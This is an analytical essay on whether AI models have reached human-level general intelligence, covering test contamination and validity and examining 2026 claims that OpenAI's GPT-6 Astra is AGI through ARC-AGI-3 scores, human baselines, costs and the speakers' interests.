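Passing the same exam can therefore be much weaker evidence of ability for a machine than for a person. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate can do legal work. If 90% of people who can do it pass the exam and only 10% of those who can't do, a pass raises the probability to 90%. Now suppose the candidate is a machine that has read thousands of past papers, so it would have a 60% chance of passing even if it couldn't do the work, and the same 90% chance if it could. A pass then raises the probability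 only to 60%.

This undermines the premise that asking more of machines is biased. Maudlin compares the situation to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not if the shopper knows that someone has filled the shop with convincing imitations. Rejecting the machine no matter how much evidence it provided would still be biased. The remedy is a better test, which for a machine usually means one with unfamiliar questions.

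The most direct way for a test to lose its validity is contamination, where test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and can work out half of the rest, it scores 70%, although its real success rate is 50%. As a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) pointed out, this can happen without cheating, because developers train on so much of the internet. Keeping the questions secret helps, but then outsiders can't judge how meaningful they are.

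Contamination doesn't explain all of Chen and colleagues' evidence. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model can't have memorised the solutions. It will have seen thousands of problems in a similar style, but so have the human contestants.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* cites medical tests on which models stayed accurate even when researchers removed key information from the questions. The models had evidently found some other way to get the answers. Small changes to the questions also made their results unstable.

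Another of their examples is rating the reliability of news sources. Language models often reached the same verdicts as people but by different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts. Using different criteria would be fine if they worked equally well, but the misplaced confidence would lead to mistakes in cases where the right answer is less obvious. These experiments date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

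Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticise definitions based on behaviour, yet they appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the original standard for AGI. This weakens their case, because Legg and Hutter's formula also scores only behaviour, so an enormous lookup table could do well on it. Their disagreement with Chen and colleagues is easier to defend as a disagreement over which behaviour counts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want evidence of success in unfamiliar and changing conditions.

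An AI system's success in one area can also be weaker evidence of its ability in others than a person's success would be. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that language models match or exceed people at purely linguistic tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. It also cites evidence from 2024 that they were much weaker at reasoning about real situations. We would not expect such a gap in a person with flawless grammar and a wide vocabulary.

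### Failing a test despite having the ability

Tests can also make a machine look less able than it is. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person who makes a grammatical mistake hasn't forgotten the grammar. A model's defenders may argue that it failed a test for some reason other than lacking the ability, just as critics may argue that it passed without having the ability.

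GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% with different harnesses are the clearest example, since the model and the puzzles were the same. Another example comes from the discussion on Leiter Reports. The statistician Gary Smith had asked language models to draw a possum and label some body parts. According to one commenter, the models drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter took this as a sign that models know text and not the world. A second commenter, who works on computer vision, thought it was probably an engineering problem, because developers had often trained the parts that handle images separately and attached them to the language model later.

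Researchers can test such explanations by asking for the same knowledge in a different form. If a model can say that a possum's ears are on its head and point to them in a photograph, its trouble with the labelled drawing comes from drawing. If it fails in every format, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't know where the ears are.

Evaluators can also fairly give a model help that removes an obstacle, but not help that supplies the ability being tested. In a history exam, for example, a student may wear reading glasses but not consult a history book. To tell the two kinds of help apart, evaluators can ask whether someone who lacked the ability could pass with the same help. Letting a model keep its own reasoning between moves in a game is like letting a person remember what they were thinking. It wouldn't enable a poor player to win, whereas telling the model the rules might.

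Some failures count against a system even when it has the knowledge to succeed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail tasks because they rely on familiar associations, although they have encoded the information they need. In a typical case, a model gives the standard answer to a famous riddle even though one detail has been changed. The model may well have the facts to solve the new version, but intelligence includes using the right knowledge at the right time, and a person who kept making this mistake would seem less intelligent.

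### What the critics want instead

Many critics have specific demands, which are fair only if ordinary people would meet them.

| Demand | Made by | Would ordinary people meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Go on learning after training | *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* | Yes |
| Learn from little data | The same post, and the philosopher Elisa Freschi | Yes, for language and everyday things |
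| Solve problems in original ways | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Yes for small problems, rarely for major ones |
| Deal with the physical world | Several commenters on the *Nature* piece | Mostly |
| Pursue goals of one's own | Will Conner, Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Yes |

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that language models have made no progress on any of the problems it lists. This is wrong about reliability, at least, since the length of task that models complete at a fixed success rate has grown quickly. The claim is more plausible for learning after training. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can invent notation to keep track of an unfamiliar puzzle but then discards it and can't build on it in later tasks. A person who had found a good notation would reuse it.

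A child of thirteen has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. Freschi argues that a baby must therefore be recognising patterns, whereas a model learns through the volume of data. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a child also learns from years of seeing and touching things, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its text, which no child does. Once trained, it can often pick up a new task from a few examples, but it normally loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

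Critics who demand originality often say that models only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. A commenter on Leiter Reports replied that these terms stop being useful when data have many dimensions. Suppose a new example has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training data on any one feature. If it has 1,000 independent features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Practically every new input would then count as extrapolation, including those that models handle well.

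Actual discoveries are better evidence. In early 2026 the main examples were solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports called the solved problems "low-hanging fruit" and found that people had already published some of the solutions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues relied on similar assessments when they argued that AI was recombining known techniques. But that description doesn't fit the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI later disclosed an AI-generated proof. Recombination is also a weak objection, because most human mathematics recombines known techniques too, and most people have never proved anything new.

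Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues base their definition on the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but call it a human-centred bias to include tasks that involve controlling a body. They could reasonably limit their claim to work at a screen, but then they would be claiming human-level intelligence only for that kind of work, which is less than their title suggests.

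Even work done at a screen can depend on knowledge that nobody writes down. On his blog, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter described research in which language models decided cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models learn from written judgments, which often leave out reasons behind the judges' decisions, especially in appeal courts. A model that reasoned better still wouldn't learn those reasons from the judgments, though it might learn them from experience in a court.

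Having goals of one's own seems less important for intelligence. Somebody who worked brilliantly on whatever others asked, and otherwise did nothing, would be strange but still intelligent. Conner's point about adapting to feedback is stronger, and it also concerns learning. Of all these demands, continued learning has the best claim to be part of human-level general intelligence. Nearly everyone can do it, and it is a large part of what an employer infers about a person from an exam result. Chen and colleagues can leave it out and still show that current models have an impressive range of abilities. But they then need to tell readers that, for these systems, passing the exam doesn't give the usual assurance that the candidate will learn the job.

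## The claims made for GPT-6 Astra, examined

Chen and colleagues' argument was about the leading models of early 2026. In September 2026, two executives linked the arrival of AGI to one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. To judge their claims, an observer needs to know which definition of AGI they meant, which system produced the evidence, which humans it was compared with, under what conditions the tests ran, what result would have counted against the claims, and what the speakers stood to gain.

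### What the executives said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" but did not say it was AGI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at a press briefing. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Android Authority, 2026). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

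OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was giving a personal opinion, and the company did not formally declare AGI. Some reports made his opinion sound like a company announcement, including The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), although that article also quotes him leaving it "up to the reader" to decide. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

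Brockman was more tentative in a Stratechery interview before the launch, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". The AGI Society cites this interview for the remark "I do think we're there", but that remark comes from the press briefing, not the interview.

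On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he deleted an earlier version of the post that gave the number as 300,000.

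Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed the term AGI but still uses it. Shortly before Astra's launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, Information Age reported. Yet he told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026). On another podcast, he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

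### Which definition did they mean?

Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI. The Next Web attributes OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" to Brockman, but the remarks it quotes don't include the phrase. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this wording leaves open which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and what tools they may use.

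Brockman came closest to stating a criterion in the Stratechery interview. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that goes on learning after its training. Brockman answered that what matters is the system's ability to learn from its user and adapt, either by changing its internal weights or by writing notes. This could be tested by giving Astra the same job for a month and measuring whether it improves. The launch post describes a feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, but gives no results from a test of this kind.

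Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's statement as a historical claim, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era although it lacked many features of later ones, and not as a report that Astra had passed a test. On this reading, Brockman was partly forecasting how people will use the word "AGI" in a few years, which nobody could check in September. He could turn out to be right because the meaning of the word had shifted.

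Huang's criterion is even harder to identify. According to TechSpot (2026), he had already declared earlier in 2026 that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. A product can be popular without being anywhere near human level, so his two declarations rest on different kinds of evidence.

### Which system produced the evidence?

The result people cited most came from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small, turn-based games that have no instructions and give players few signs of progress. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms in the right order. Astra kept track of them in a shorthand it had made up, listing which mechanism to extend, retract or shorten next.

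ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At each level it used both its standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and OpenAI's adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
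| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Some reports, including Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), give the best standard score as 66%, but ARC Prize's own table lists 62.7%.

The 99.9% is therefore a result for Astra together with particular software. Nvidia has since built a similar harness for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web. If clearing these games with suitable software were enough for AGI, Opus 5 would qualify too, but Huang credited only Astra.

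Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but this is mostly evidence about the internal model that found the proof. The AGI Society describes that model as more capable than Astra. Astra formalised and verified the proof, which doesn't show that it could have found it.

Astra's own contributions to mathematics were smaller. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. According to OpenAI, Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

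### Which humans were the baseline?

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. This is a higher standard than it may seem, because it leaves out the people who didn't complete the level.

Suppose ten people try a level, four give up, and the others finish in 20, 24, 30, 34, 50 and 60 moves. The baseline is 32 moves, which only three of the ten players beat. In its maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. (That run scored 98.6%. The 99.9% came from a different one.)

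The payments may have made people look less efficient than they are, though. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine attempted games, plus $5 for each game they completed. They earned nothing extra for using few moves, so someone in a hurry might have tried things out instead of stopping to think. Even so, a machine that needs half as many moves as a typical successful player is very probably at human level on these games.

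OpenAI's launch post has no such baseline for most of its other results. Its tables compare Astra with other AI models, which can show that it is the best model but not that it matches people.

### Under what conditions, and which score counts?

The case for using the 62.7% score is that the standard harness tests every company's model the same way. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The standard harness also allows a fair comparison with earlier models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%.

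The case for accepting the 99.9% score is that the adapter only lets Astra remember its own reasoning, as the human players could. The adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, and OpenAI states that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score without the adapter. This suggests that Astra struggled with the standard harness mainly because it lost track of earlier work, rather than because it couldn't understand the games.

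The 99.9% score is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people, and the 62.7% score for comparing it with other models. A third harness did not allow a fair comparison with people, because it let Astra write and run its own programs. For one game, Astra built a maze solver and then added code to predict how the guards would move. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

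The headline scores also leave out cost. Astra learned in fewer moves than people did, but at greater expense. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, that would be about $139 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted, before bonuses.

OpenAI also changed some of its published figures after the launch. The Next Web reports that Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered metrics. Astra's published hallucination rate on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considered the changes less suspicious, because scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Variation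 of that size can change which company's model is ahead, but it hardly affects whether Astra plays these games as well as people do.

### What would have counted against the claims?

Neither speaker named a result that would have changed his mind. If Astra had scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, Brockman could have pointed to its skill at operating a computer, which he also associated with the start of the AGI era, or said that the next model would cross the threshold. His statement in the Stratechery interview covers at least three models, so one model's failure wouldn't refute it.

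Some critics were more specific. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". His prediction is better than Brockman's because it could turn out to be wrong. But if he is right, those failures would count against calling Astra AGI only under definitions that require the abilities it lacks, and only some definitions would require an ability such as tying shoelaces.

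Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and cited the ten tasks from his own bet with Miles Brundage. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. It pointed out that he had helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI, and that several tasks in the bet look more like tests of superintelligence. The bet dates from 2024, so Marcus didn't choose its tasks in response to Astra, but the ten-domain definition would have been a fairer standard for human-level ability.

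### What did the speakers stand to gain?

Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI uses, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web. In the post declaring AGI, Huang also wrote that another 400,000 chips would come online next. He was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, which was raising about $3 billion. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, López de Mántaras called the statements by OpenAI's executives a marketing strategy to attract venture capital.

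These interests make Brockman's and Huang's statements weaker evidence for the claims, though they don't make the claims false. If Huang would have praised his customer's model in these terms whether or not it was AGI, his post provides hardly any evidence, and the argument has to rest on the test results.

A statement is also more informative when the speaker stands to lose something by making it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, so Brockman could give his opinion without putting any payments at risk.

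On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns. His essay is harder to dismiss as sales talk because a slowdown could cost his employer money, although warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it. But he was writing about safety, and a system doesn't have to be AGI to be dangerous.

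### Older tests and other benchmarks

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and stressed that none of them is generally accepted. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. A newer model might well match its predecessors, but success at the imitation game depended heavily on the persona prompt, so a stronger model wouldn't automatically pass.

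Other proposed tests require a physical body. In the Coffee Test, for example, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which Astra can't attempt without a robot to control. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how many of the proposed tests nobody has run on Astra.

Results on newer benchmarks vary widely. The scores below are from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
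|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Using a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra is better at mathematics than nearly any person, but its score of 41.4% on professional work doesn't show that it is less than half as good as a person at that work. The score means that Astra got 41.4% of the available marks, and a skilled person might get 95% or 30%. Without a human baseline, a low score could reflect hard tasks as easily as a weakness that people don't share.

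An independent evaluator, Artificial Analysis, found less overall progress. Astra scored 61 on the evaluator's general index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web. Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI because of its overall ability has to explain why a rival model with a higher score didn't qualify.

### The verdict under each definition

Under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, the evidence doesn't support the claim. As the blog Tech Trenches pointed out, OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points below Sol, an older model, on a benchmark weighted by economic value. A gap of that size means Sol would win about 61% of direct comparisons. Much valuable work is also physical, and nobody has shown that Astra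 can do it. OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans", is too vague to judge the claim by.

The claim is strongest under the learning-efficiency definition, because Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn, and a count of moves doesn't include what Astra learned in training. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That seems right, particularly as Huxiu reported that Astra discards the notation it invents and can't build on it in later tasks.

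Legg and Hutter's formula would probably give Astra a higher score than earlier language models, but it can't settle whether AGI has arrived, because it doesn't define a human level.

Astra is AGI under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which requires generality but no particular level of performance. The leading models of 2023 also met that definition, so Huang's statement is true in this sense but would have been just as true three years earlier.

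### Since September

OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. That result supports the same verdict under the economic definition for a newer model than the one Huang praised. It is also relevant to Brockman's more tentative prediction, which covered the next model as well as Astra.

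The gap may be closing quickly, since the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. If later models do most jobs better than people, Brockman may be right that the AGI era began around this time. Huang's claim would still be wrong under the economic definition, because he said AGI had already arrived with Astra.
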